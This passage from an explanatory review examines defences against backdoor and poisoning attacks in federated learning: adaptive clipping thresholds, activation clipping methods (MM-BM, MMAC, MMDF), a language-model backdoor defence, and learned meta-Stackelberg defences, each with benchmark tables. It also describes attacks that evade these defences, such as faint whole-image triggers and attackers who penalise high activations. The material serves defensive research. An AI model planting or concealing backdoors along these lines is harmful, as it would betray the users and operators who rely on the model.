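$$\tau_t = \min\big(\text{median}(d_{ij}) + \sigma,\ \tau_{t-1}\big)\times\frac{1}{1+\gamma\sigma\lambda(t)}$$

Each $d_{ij}$ is the distance from the client's model to a neighbour's, and the median of these is the typical distance. The term $\sigma$ is the median absolute deviation, which measures spread as the median gap between each distance and the typical one. Adding it allows for honest clients with unusual data. The minimum keeps the threshold from rising above its previous value $\tau_{t-1}$, so attackers can't loosen it later by sending distant models. The final factor tightens the threshold further as training goes on, and faster when the distances are more spread out.

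Suppose a client has ten neighbours. Eight are honest, at distances of 0.8, 0.9 and so on up to 1.5, and two are malicious, at 4 and 5. The median is 1.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.25, so their sum is 1.5. Suppose also that the previous threshold was higher than 1.5, $\gamma$ is 0.3 and training is halfway through. The factor is then 1/1.0375, or 0.964, and the new threshold is 1.45. The client rejects both malicious models and the honest one at 1.5.

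If the distances stay the same in the next round, the client multiplies 1.45 by the factor again. This lowers the threshold to 1.39 and excludes the honest neighbour at 1.4 as well. ABALANCE therefore depends on honest models growing more alike during training. If differences in their data keep these models apart, the client gradually excludes them. The factor also depends on the scale of the distances, so the same $\gamma$ tightens the threshold faster in a model whose distances are larger.

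Unlike clipping, the rule leaves accepted models at full strength, including malicious ones just inside the threshold. This may be why ABALANCE did worse than plain clipping against both optimised triggers on CIFAR-10. It was much more reliable on easier tasks. In the HAR tests, only ABALANCE and one other defence suppressed Neurotoxin in all six network shapes. On traffic signs, ABALANCE weakened sharply when more than a third of all clients were malicious.

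### Why two benchmarks disagree about FLAME

Bouchiha and colleagues also ran some of the defences with a central server. FLAME was among the best, with a backdoor success rate of roughly 16% to 21%. The backdoor kept working to the end under plain clipping and some other defences. But in BackFed, whose tests differ from these in almost every respect, FLAME made several attacks on CIFAR-10 more successful.

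| | BackDFL with a server | BackFed on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Six activities, from phone sensors | Ten classes of photographs |
| Model | Small network with two hidden layers | ResNet-18 |
| Clients in each round | All, by default | 10 of 100, at random |
| Malicious clients | 15% | 10% |
| Poisoned share of their data | 25% | 31% |
| Attack | Neurotoxin | Fixed, split and optimised triggers, and rare inputs |
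| Length of training | 50 to 300 rounds in total | 2,000 rounds before the attack |

The share of malicious clients can't explain the result, because it was higher in BackDFL. The task and the attack probably matter most. Bouchiha and colleagues describe HAR as one of their lightest tasks and Neurotoxin as one of the least stealthy attacks. FLAME failed in both benchmarks when they used the same attack and task, IBA on CIFAR-10. The backdoor succeeded every time in BackFed and 87% to 88% of the time in BackDFL's network without a server.

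Client sampling may also contribute. When all 20 clients take part, FLAME's filter compares twice as many updates as in a BackFed round, and they come from the same clients every time. BackFed draws ten clients at random from 100, so the mix of data changes from round to round and each wrongly rejected honest update matters more.

The stage of training could have a similar effect. In BackFed, Dao and colleagues attacked a model that had already converged. Honest updates vary more in direction at that stage than earlier in training, which should make a malicious one harder to spot. The attack also lasted 300 rounds, ten times as long as in BackDFL's main comparison. That may help explain why A3FL reached almost 100% against FLAME on CIFAR-10 in BackFed but only 40% to 44% in BackDFL, even though BackDFL had no server to protect its clients.

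## Limiting neuron activations after training

All the thresholds so far apply during training. After training, a server can also cap the numbers that individual neurons pass on when the model processes an input. This method, called activation clipping, leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

### How a cap weakens a backdoor

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. In most image models, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output has no upper limit. Capping activations at $z$ replaces each activation $a$ with $\min(a, z)$.

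Suppose a model compares a score for "car" with a score for "bird", and the bird score is 1 plus the activation of one neuron.

| Image | Car score | Activation | Bird score | Bird score with a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary bird | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Car with the trigger | 8 | 12 | 13 | 3 |

The cap changes the model's label for the triggered car from bird to car, and doesn't affect either ordinary image. A cap below 2 would also start to lower the real bird's score.

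In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) explain why backdoors tend to produce such large activations. Real birds vary from picture to picture, but the trigger is usually the same in every poisoned image, so the model overfits to it. The trigger also has to outweigh everything in the image that indicates the true class.

They illustrate this with a linear model, whose score for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot x$. Suppose that training gives the labelled class of every example a lead of at least $\tau$ over the other classes. Take a clean image $x$ of class $s$, and a poisoned copy with the trigger $v$ added and the label changed to $t$. Then

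$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \ge \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad (w_t - w_s)\cdot(x+v) \ge \tau$$

and adding the two inequalities gives

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the true class's lead and then build a lead for the target class. In the example, it adds 11 to the bird score, 6 to cancel the car's lead and 5 to put the bird ahead. The evidence that backdoors work this way in deep networks comes from experiments.

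### Choosing the caps from clean images

*MM-BD* is mainly about detecting backdoors, but it also describes a way to suppress them, called MM-BM. Some later papers call it NeuroClip. The defender needs the finished model and a small set $D$ of clean, labelled images. It looks for the lowest caps that keep the model accurate on those images:

$$\min_{z}\ \sum_{l}\lVert z_l\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{accuracy of the capped model on } D \ge \pi$$

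Here $z_l$ is the list of caps in layer $l$, and $\pi$ is the minimum accuracy, which Wang and colleagues set to 95%. Their uncapped models scored only about 91% on test images, so a server would have to set the minimum relative to its own model's accuracy.

Accuracy changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise directly. The algorithm therefore minimises

$$\text{average of } \big(\bar g_c(x) - g_c(x)\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_l\lVert z_l\rVert$$

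where $g_c(x)$ is the original model's score for class $c$, $\bar g_c(x)$ is the capped model's score, and the average covers all clean images and classes. The first term keeps the scores on clean images close to their original values, and the second pushes the caps down.

The caps start so high that they have no effect. After each step, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ to tighten the caps if the accuracy on $D$ is at least $\pi$, and lowers $\lambda$ otherwise. Wang and colleagues capped only three layers near the input, with one cap for all the neurons that apply the same filter to different parts of the image. The process took about 25 seconds per model.

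### Results for different triggers

The main tests used a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives backdoor success, then clean accuracy, for an attack that targets images from all nine other classes.

| Trigger | No caps | 20 clean images per class | 500 clean images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.9% / 91.6% | 1.8% / 90.6% | 1.7% / 90.2% |
| Single-colour patch | 98.4% / 91.4% | 5.0% / 89.8% | 1.2% / 90.2% |
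| Faint noisy patch | 96.9% / 91.5% | 9.9% / 90.8% | 2.3% / 89.9% |
| One brightened pixel | 91.3% / 91.1% | 9.0% / 88.3% | 2.4% / 89.7% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 99.9% / 91.1% | 99.5% / 90.7% | 53.1% / 90.2% |

With 200 clean images in total, MM-BM reduced the success rates of four of the five backdoors to below 10% and lowered clean accuracy by at most about 3 points. It had practically no effect on the chessboard backdoor.

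Results on other datasets were similar but less consistent. The noise patch's success rate fell to 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and 1.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. On the German traffic sign dataset, the single bright pixel still worked 26.8% of the time and the chessboard 78.2%.

Neural Attention Distillation, an existing method that retrains the model on clean images, cut the chessboard attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 3.0%. But it used 250 images per class and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points, to 81.1%.

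These results are encouraging for federated learning because activation clipping nearly eliminated patch triggers, while norm clipping did little against a fixed patch in Dao and colleagues' benchmark. However, Wang and colleagues poisoned the training data of centrally trained models, and a backdoor built up through many small federated updates may not produce the same large activations.

### Limiting the model's confidence

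A follow-up by Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, changes what the caps are meant to reduce. MM-BM penalises high caps, whatever effect the neurons have on the answer. The new method, MMAC, penalises the largest margin the capped model can produce for each class, where the margin is the lead of that class's score over the next highest. It minimises

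$$\text{average of } \big(\bar g_c(x) - g_c(x)\big)^2 + \lambda \times \text{average over } c \text{ of } \max_{x}\Big[\bar g_c(x) - \max_{k\ne c}\bar g_k(x)\Big]$$

The first average is again over clean images. The maximum in the second term is taken over all possible images, including meaningless ones. To estimate this maximum, the algorithm starts from random images and changes them step by step to make the model as confident as possible in class $c$. It then adjusts the caps to reduce that confidence, and repeats the search every few rounds. This takes about 274 seconds per model, 11 times as long as MM-BM.

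Another method, MMDF, keeps both the original and the capped model and compares their margins for the class that the original model chose. In the example, the margin for "bird" on the triggered car is +5 without the cap and −5 with it, a drop of 10, while the ordinary images show no drop. If the drop is far outside the range seen on clean images, MMDF replaces the original answer with the capped model's best alternative. Otherwise it keeps the original answer.

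The follow-up compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, giving each method 50 clean images (presumably per class, as in *MM-BD*). The table cells again show backdoor success and clean accuracy.

| Attack | No caps | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.4% / 91.6% | 1.5% / 89.1% | 2.2% / 88.4% | 0.1% / 89.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 96.3% / 90.9% | 9.9% / 86.2% | 4.2% / 88.0% | 2.7% / 87.0% |
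| Different trigger for each image | 94.3% / 90.7% | 1.6% / 86.1% | 1.7% / 89.0% | 3.4% / 89.2% |
| Faint chessboard | 99.3% / 91.3% | 81.8% / 88.5% | 26.2% / 87.9% | 0.5% / 89.1% |
| No attack | – / 91.4% | – / 88.7% | – / 87.5% | – / 89.0% |

The new objective helped most against the chessboard, but results varied so much between models that the average of 26.2% doesn't reliably indicate how any single model did. MMDF's 0.5% also overstates its performance, because once MMDF flags an image, it rules out the attacker's target class, and the attack fails even if the new answer is wrong too. MMDF gave the correct class for only 67% of the chessboard images.

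### Why the caps are easier to tune

Li and colleagues point out that a defence applied after training does not interfere with the updates. It can't slow honest learning or change where training settles. The server also doesn't need to know the norms of honest updates or guess the number of attackers. Li and colleagues later tune activation clipping jointly with other defences.

A server operator using norm clipping may discover that the bound is poor only after hundreds of rounds. The operator can test a set of activation caps in minutes, measure clean accuracy before release, and restore the original model if accuracy falls too far. The operator mainly has to choose the minimum accuracy, and the algorithm computes the individual caps.

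In the follow-up's tests, the caps lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 to 3.9 points even when nobody had attacked the model. Clients receive the uncapped model in every round of training, so the caps protect only those who wait for the final version.

### The need for clean data

Two hundred labelled images is a small requirement by the field's standards. According to *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), defences that rely on clean data often assume an amount equal to 5% of the training set, which would be 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Many federated servers, however, have no data at all.

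The clean images also have to represent all the clients' data. In the example, a rare kind of bird might legitimately produce an activation of 5. If none appeared in the clean set, the algorithm could still choose a cap of 2, and the accuracy measured on that set would not show the harm to images of that bird.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report much less favourable results from an independent test in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*. They used spiking networks, which process information as brief pulses, trained to recognise hand gestures. The defender had 20 labelled examples per class.

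| Trigger | Backdoor success before and after MM-BM | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.7% → 73.1% |
| Fixed | 100% → 46.1% | 98.1% → 82.5% |
| Moving | 100% → 18.3% | 97.2% → 73.7% |
| Different for each input | 100% → 1.4% | 84.7% → 71.8% |

A spiking neuron outputs only 0 or 1, so Li, Liu and colleagues had to cap the weights of its connections instead of its activation. The poor results may therefore come from this adaptation and may not apply to ordinary networks. Accuracy measured on the images used to choose the caps can also be misleading. The target was 85%, but accuracy on separate test data fell short of it in all four cases.

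The paper's own method caps weights from above and below and doesn't need labels. To limit the damage to clean accuracy, it first identifies the class the attacker is probably targeting, then uses the capped model only for inputs that the original model assigns to that class. This kept accuracy on unattacked models at 97.1%, but the moving trigger still worked 38.1% of the time.

### Success on an unknown trigger

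The defender can measure how much the caps reduce clean accuracy, but not whether they have suppressed the backdoor. With 20 clean images per class, MM-BM left clean accuracy at 90.6% for the noise patch and 90.7% for the chessboard. One backdoor was almost gone and the other still worked nearly every time, so a server could not have distinguished the two cases by clean accuracy alone.

The detector in *MM-BD* needs no clean data. It searches for the largest margin of each class and reports a backdoor if one class stands out. On CIFAR-10 it detected between 77% and 100% of backdoored models, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones.

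Recent tests suggest that a server shouldn't treat a negative result as proof of safety:

- Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, tested a faint trigger that covers the whole image. The target class had a maximum margin of 5.03, inside the range of 4.73 to 5.96 for the other classes, so the detector found nothing.
- In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), the detector missed all ten models trained to represent poisoned and clean images alike. An improved version found 40% of them.
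- *ArcGen* (2025) reports that the detector's performance on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, depended heavily on the network's design. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.94.

Activation caps may still suppress a backdoor that the detector misses. Wang and colleagues trained models specifically to keep the target class's margin low. The strongest version evaded detection, but MM-BM reduced the average success rate of these attacks to 2.3%.

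### Backdoors that use ordinary activations

The chessboard pattern changes each pixel value by at most 3 out of 255. Wang and colleagues found that it raises activations only slightly above their levels on clean images, and they suggest that the model learns to recognise it through small changes in many neurons.

In the example, the trigger raised one neuron from 1 to 12, adding 11 to the bird score. Suppose it instead raises 11 neurons from 1 to 2 each. The bird score rises by the same amount, but no activation exceeds the cap of 2. A cap of 1.4 on each neuron would remove 6.6 of the 11 points and make the car score the highest again, but it would also lower the bird score for images of real birds that depend on those neurons activating above 1.4.

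In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defence, fully controls training and penalises any activation above the caps on triggered images. With the strongest penalty, the backdoor succeeded 53.1% of the time against MMAC, but clean accuracy had fallen to 77.8% before any defence, which might arouse suspicion. With a milder penalty, clean accuracy was 88.7% and the backdoor succeeded 15.8% of the time. Against MMDF, every version of the attack succeeded less than 6% of the time.

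Optimised triggers that fool even an honestly trained model could be harder to stop, because such a model has no planted backdoor and may have no abnormal neuron to cap. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that the activations a backdoor relies on depend on how the attacker planted it, and warns against assuming in advance which neurons are responsible.

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) instead limits a language model's internal features by reference to a trusted model, the pretrained one from which fine-tuning began. On two text-classification datasets, this generally cut backdoor success to below 10%, never left it above 15%, and largely preserved clean accuracy. On a third dataset, up to 28% of attacks still succeeded, and triggers based on writing style were among the hardest to remove. A server that coordinates federated fine-tuning already has the pretrained model,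 so it could use it as the reference too, provided that model is free of backdoors.

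## Learning the thresholds by simulating attackers

A server that combines norm clipping, a robust aggregation rule and activation clipping has several thresholds to set, and the best value of one may depend on the others. In *Meta Stackelberg Game*, Li and colleagues train a program against simulated attackers to set these thresholds, then use it to adjust them in each round of real training. On CIFAR-10 the program did much better than most defences tuned by hand, but this result depends on how much information the server has about the attack in advance.

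### The hand-tuned defences

The federation had 100 clients, and the server picked 10 per round. In the standard backdoor attack, five clients trained only on poisoned images and sent their updates unscaled. In the distributed attack, 20 clients each planted one of four pieces of the trigger. Some tests combined a backdoor with an untargeted attack by other clients.

One hand-tuned defence clipped the updates and then took the median of each parameter. Li and colleagues tried seven clipping bounds for it: 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. These are far below the bounds of 3 and 5 in the digit experiment, probably because each client here took only one training step per round, which makes its update short. The other hand-tuned defence combined activation clipping with FLTrust, a rule that gives more weight to updates whose direction resembles an update computed from root data. For this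 one they tried activation caps of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In both cases they looked for the value with the highest score, defined as

$$\text{score} = \text{clean accuracy} - \text{backdoor success rate}$$

Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then backdoor success.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Clipping and median | FLTrust and activation clipping | Learned defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% / 10.0% | 52.8% / 12.1% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 70.5% / 10.0% |
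| Standard backdoor | 71.4% / 100% | 52.0% / 53.4% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 71.1% / 1.4% |
| Distributed backdoor | 70.1% / 78.2% | 49.4% / 62.6% | 66.2% / 99.5% | 67.0% / 28.4% |
| Untargeted and standard backdoor | 31.0% / 82.2% | 51.0% / 57.8% | 68.2% / 2.7% | 69.5% / 0.3% |
| Untargeted and distributed backdoor | 11.2% / 18.2% | 48.4% / 63.4% | 60.3% / 84.2% | 69.3% / 21.4% |

With no attack, clipping with the median lowered clean accuracy by 18 points compared with plain averaging. The standard backdoor still succeeded against it more than half the time. The learned defence cut that backdoor's success rate to 1.4% with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

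FLTrust with activation clipping also stopped the standard backdoor, if its entry is correct. The entry matches the no-attack entry to four digits, which may be a copying error. An unattacked model scores about 10% on the backdoor measure, so the difference between 10.6% and 1.4% is weak evidence of how well each defence removed the backdoor. The learned defence had a much clearer advantage against the distributed backdoor, which succeeded 28.4% of the time against it and 99.5% of the time against FLTrust with activation clipping.

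### Why clipping looks so costly

All these figures are averages over 500 rounds, so they depend on learning speed as well as on the quality of the final model. Suppose a model's accuracy climbs steadily from 10% to 75% and then stays there. Its average is 72% if the climb takes 50 rounds and 59% if it takes 250, although the final accuracy is the same. Some of the 18 points may therefore reflect slower training that more rounds would make up for.

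The median is also partly responsible. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, the median alone lowered clean accuracy by about 21 points. Li and colleagues do not state which clipping bound their search chose for the table, but their appendix lists a bound of 1 for this defence. If that bound was used, clipping probably affected few updates, and the median would have caused most of the loss.

Further tuning results at the end of the appendix cover clipping without the median and activation clipping without FLTrust, which separates the two effects.

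| Defence | Distributed backdoor | Untargeted and standard backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping bound 0.2 | 63.1% / 99.9% | 60.6% / 51.2% |
| Clipping bound 0.1 | 51.9% / 69.9% | 49.2% / 21.0% |
| Clipping bound 0.05 | 36.1% / 43.9% | 36.1% / 22.5% |
| Activation cap 10 | 62.2% / 99.7% | 10.0% / 0.2% |
| Activation cap 6 | 61.4% / 99.8% | 10.0% / 0% |
| Activation cap 1 | 25.2% / 0.0% | 10.0% / 0% |

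Clipping alone can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. Against the distributed backdoor, lowering the bound from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced clean accuracy by 27 points, and the backdoor still worked 44% of the time. None of the three bounds gave an acceptable model.

At a bound of 0.2, the distributed backdoor succeeded more often than it did under plain averaging. This could happen if honest updates were longer than malicious ones, because clipping would then shorten the honest updates more and increase the attackers' share of the average. It could also be chance, since Li and colleagues fixed the random seeds and do not report how much results vary between runs.

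In the right-hand column, activation clipping left clean accuracy at 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The clipping acts only on the finished model, after the untargeted attack has already ruined training. A server that may face both kinds of attack therefore needs a defence during training as well.

### A score that needs the trigger

A real server cannot compute this score because it cannot measure the backdoor success rate without the trigger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes manual tuning nearly impossible in practice.

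Even if the server had the trigger, it would have to know which attack it faced before choosing a bound, because the best bound depends on the attack. Among the three bounds in the table, 0.05 scores highest against the distributed backdoor (−8 points, compared with −18 at 0.1 and −37 at 0.2), while 0.1 scores highest against the combined attack (28 points, compared with 14 at 0.05 and 9 at 0.2).

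The score can also favour a useless model, because it weights a point of clean accuracy and a point of backdoor success equally. Against the distributed backdoor, the highest score in the table is 25 points, for an activation cap of 1, but that model classifies only a quarter of ordinary images correctly.

Tuning also takes many training runs, whereas a federation of phones or hospitals normally trains its model once. Seven clipping bounds and five activation caps make 35 combinations, and adding ten possible trimming rates would bring the total to 350.

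### The server and the attacker as players

Li and colleagues describe the problem as a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy first and the follower chooses the best response to it. The server leads because an attacker can study its defence and adapt. The game is Markov because the next state depends only on the current state and the players' current actions. It is Bayesian because the server knows only the probability of facing each type of attacker.

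| Term | Symbol | Meaning in federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type | $\xi$ | The goal, method and settings of every malicious client, including any trigger and target answer |
| Prior | $Q$ | The probability the server gives to each attack type |
| State | $s^t$ | The shared model at round $t$ |
| Server's action | $a_D^t$ | The clipping bound, trimming rate and activation cap for that round |
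| Attacker's action | $a_A^t$ | The updates that the malicious clients send |
| Policies | $\theta$, $\phi$ | The parameters of two neural networks, which choose the server's and the attacker's actions from the state |
| Rewards | $r_D^t$, $r_A^t$ | How well the round went for each side |

The trimming rate is the share of the highest and lowest values that the server discards for each parameter before averaging the rest. The server can also replace the activation cap with a pruning rate, which controls how many suspicious neurons it removes. Its policy takes only the last two hidden layers of the model as input and outputs three numbers, which keeps the problem manageable.

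The server tries to maximise its total reward over $H$ rounds:

$$J_D(\theta, \phi, \xi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^t\, r_D^t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. It is 0.99 in the experiments, so a reward 100 rounds ahead counts 37% as much as one now. This objective lets the policy slow learning in one round if that prevents a backdoor from building up later. According to Li and colleagues, earlier methods that adjust the bound during training, including Guo and colleagues' dynamic clipping, are myopic because they do not plan ahead in this way.

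### From a fixed strategy to one that adapts

The usual solution to such a game is a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium. The server chooses the policy that does best on average over all attack types, given that each type of attacker will respond as well as it can:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\big[J_D(\theta,\phi_\xi^*,\xi)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \phi_\xi^* \in \arg\max_{\phi} J_A(\theta,\phi,\xi)$$

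Here $J_A$ is the attacker's total reward, and $\phi_\xi^*$ is the best response of an attacker of type $\xi$. In an earlier workshop paper, *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, the same group (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) objects that this policy stays fixed throughout training. A fixed policy cannot use what the attacker's behaviour reveals about its type as training goes on.

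Their alternative is the meta-Stackelberg equilibrium. The server looks for a policy that becomes good after a little further learning against the actual attacker. If $\tau$ is a record of the states and actions observed so far, and $\hat\nabla J_D(\tau)$ is the direction in which that record suggests changing the policy, the server solves

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[J_D(\theta+\eta\hat\nabla J_D(\tau),\ \phi_\xi^*,\ \xi)\big]$$

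where $\eta$ is the size of the learning step. The attacker's best response is now to the adapted policy, $\theta+\eta\hat\nabla J_D(\tau)$, so an attacker that also adapts is part of the problem from the start.

A toy version has two equally likely attacks. The best clipping bound is 1 against the first and 3 against the second, and the server's loss is the squared difference between its bound and the best one. A server that must keep one bound chooses 2 and has a loss of 1 under either attack. If it can take one learning step with $\eta = 0.25$ once the attack has begun, the bound moves from 2 to 1.5 under the first attack or 2.5 under the second, and the loss falls to 0.25. After three steps the loss is about 0.016.

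The toy server uses its loss to determine which way to move the threshold. A real server has to estimate its reward, which is the hardest part of learning a threshold against backdoors.

### Practising in simulation

Before real training starts, the server simulates a small version of the federation. Li and colleagues give the server 100 images for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10 as root data. Generative models trained on altered copies of these images then produce enough artificial data for ten simulated clients.

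The server also has to simulate attackers with little information about them. The 2023 version of the method, described in Li, Xu and colleagues' *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)*, uses the worst case within a rough estimate. If between 10% and 40% of clients might be malicious, the server trains against 40%. When the trigger is unknown, another generative model produces triggers that are as effective as possible in the simulation.

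The server's reward then has to reflect backdoors whose target it does not know. The technical report uses

$$r_D = -\lambda F(w) + (1-\lambda)\,\min_{c}\, L_c(w)$$

where $F(w)$ is the model's loss on ordinary data and $L_c(w)$ is its loss on triggered images when class $c$ counts as the correct answer. A low $L_c$ means that the trigger readily produces answer $c$. By maximising the smallest of these losses, the server tries to make every possible target hard to reach. This plays the same role as the hand-tuner's score, but the server can compute it because it invented the triggers itself.

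Each round of practice has four steps:

1. The server draws a batch of attack types (ten in the experiments).
2. It adapts a copy of its policy to each one.
3. Each simulated attacker learns to beat the copy adapted to it.
4. The server trains further against these improved attackers and moves its original policy towards the average of the results.

Li and colleagues repeat this 100 times for CIFAR-10, with simulated training runs of 500 rounds. This takes at least 500,000 simulated rounds to prepare for 1,000 real ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a broad set of practice attacks can make this stage very slow.

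A simpler version, the one in the main table of results, leaves out the third step and trains only against attacks that follow fixed rules.

### Adapting during real training

Once real training begins, the server keeps adjusting its policy for the first 50 rounds on MNIST and the first 100 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues do this extra learning while the server waits for clients to respond, which often takes up to ten minutes. In each round, the server applies activation clipping to a copy of the model to estimate the reward. Clients receive the clipped copy only when they leave or when training ends.

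To see whether both stages are necessary, they tested each one alone against an untargeted attack.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Adaptation only | 41.3% | 37.6% |
| Both | 89.5% | 68.6% |

The figures are average clean accuracy. The bottom row comes from separate tests of the full method against the same attack. The MNIST tests used the version trained against attackers that learn, and the CIFAR-10 tests used the simpler version.

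On CIFAR-10, the policy learned in simulation was almost useless until it adapted, so the simulation must have differed greatly from the real federation. The server may therefore be poorly protected in the early rounds. Backdoors planted early tend to fade, so this weakness is less serious than it seems, but an attacker who stays can keep attacking after the adaptation period.

### What the main comparison tested

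The learned defence had already been trained against each individual attack in the main table, and only the combinations were new. The results show that it can recognise a familiar attack and choose suitable thresholds, which is useful, but they provide little evidence about attacks it wasn't trained against.

The comparison also does not show how much of the benefit comes from learning. The learned defence combines clipping, trimming and activation clipping, whereas the hand-tuned defences use other combinations. Li and colleagues do not test the same three components with fixed, hand-tuned values, which might do nearly as well against a single known attack. They also do not report the thresholds the policy chose, so a server operator cannot copy them.

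The 2023 technical report compares a learned policy with a fixed defense that combines norm clipping at a bound of 2 and activation clipping at a cap of 7. But its federation had similar training settings to the later one, where a bound of 0.2 was already too loose to stop the distributed backdoor. A bound of 2 probably did almost nothing, so the fixed defense is a weak baseline.

On MNIST, Li and colleagues tested the version trained against attackers that learn. They compared it with Krum and CRFL, which clips the shared model and adds noise. The table gives average backdoor success over 250 rounds.

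| Attack | Krum | CRFL | Learned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor | 82.6% | 42.5% | 0.9% |
| Distributed backdoor | 43.9% | 21.5% | 22.6% |
| Backdoor that learns | 99.0% | 89.9% | 21.0% |

In the last attack, the malicious clients used reinforcement learning, which means trying different actions and repeating those that earn the highest reward. They trained against each defence beforehand. The learned defence performed by far the best against this attacker, which is the strongest evidence in its favour. Against the distributed backdoor, however, it did no better than CRFL, whose settings stayed fixed. Li and colleagues give no clean accuracy for these tests, so the table does not show how much any of the defences lowered it.

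Training against attackers that learn also helped with untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, the full version adapted quickly to an attacker that learned, while the simpler version failed to adapt. In the technical report, the full version kept clean accuracy at about 90% on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10 under this attack. Against attacks that follow fixed rules, it was less than 5% worse than the simpler version once the model had nearly converged.

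### When the server does not know the trigger

A server usually has no knowledge of a backdoor's trigger or target class, and Li and colleagues test these two gaps separately. In one test on CIFAR-10, the server was given the trigger but not the target class. In the other, it was given the target class, "truck", but simulated attacks with invented triggers before facing a different, fixed pattern. The attacker used reinforcement learning in both tests.

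With an unknown target, the defence was unstable because the policy sometimes protected the wrong class. It reduced backdoor success by nearly two thirds, according to the technical report. With an unknown trigger, the backdoor still succeeded nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. When the server knew both the trigger and the target, and practised on the clients' real data, the defence almost eliminated the backdoor. Li and colleagues describe this last case as an upper limit that may be unrealistic.

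The trigger matters so much because, during real training, the server estimates its reward by generating triggers and testing the model on them. If the real trigger is quite different, the model can respond to it without responding to any of the generated ones. The estimated reward then stays high, which gives the policy no signal to tighten the clipping bound. Adaptation works well against untargeted attacks because they lower clean accuracy, which the server can estimate.

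No test combined an unknown trigger with an unknown target, although servers normally face both. Li and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients and the heterogeneity of the data, but only for an untargeted attack of a known kind. The learned defence did better than Krum and clipping with the median in each of these tests. Li and colleagues leave language models and backdoors on rare inputs to future work. Leaving out rare inputs is a serious omission because backdoors on them are among those that clipping handles worst.

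### What the theorems guarantee

Li and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by slightly changing its policy. The number of iterations grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the number of samples per iteration as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes four times as many iterations and 16 times as many samples per iteration, or 64 times as many samples in total.

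An equilibrium of this kind is not necessarily the best policy, since a large change might still improve it. The proof also assumes that the game is strictly competitive, meaning that anything that helps one side hurts the other. This is true of an attacker who wants to ruin the model. Pan and colleagues maintain that it also holds for backdoors, but a backdoor attacker and the server both want the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so an update that improves clean accuracy can benefit both. The experiments use Reptile, a faster approximation that ignores some of the terms in the analysed algorithm.

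Another result concerns attacks that the server has never practised against. It limits how much the server's total reward can differ from its average in practice:

$$\text{difference} \le \frac{2\eta G^2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert d_{\text{new}}-d_i\rVert_{TV} + \frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\Big\lVert d_{\text{new}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d_i\Big\rVert_{TV}$$

Here $m$ is the number of practice attacks, $d_i$ describes how training tends to unfold under attack $i$, and $G$ is an upper bound on the size of the gradients. The total variation distance $TV$ is 0 when two attacks lead to the same distribution of outcomes and 1 when their outcomes never overlap.

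The limit is useful only for attacks that closely resemble the practice ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 500 rounds, the fraction in the second term is about 99. Each round's reward is at most 1 in the proof, so 99 is also roughly the largest total reward the server could earn. If the new attack produces updates that no practice attack would produce, the distance is 1 and the theorem does not rule out complete failure of the defence. Small differences in each round also accumulate over hundreds of rounds, so even fairly similar attacks could be far apart on this measure.

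Li and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks that were not in the practice set. Average clean accuracy on MNIST was about 87% under both, slightly higher than under the practice attack. However, one of the two was a restricted version of the practice attack, and both were untargeted.

### Root data and privacy

The method depends on good root data. Against an untargeted attack on MNIST, average clean accuracy was 89.5% with 100 root images, 85.5% with 60, and 69.0% with a set of 20 that lacked two of the ten digits. Accuracy also fell to 75.7% when the root data were strongly biased towards one digit.

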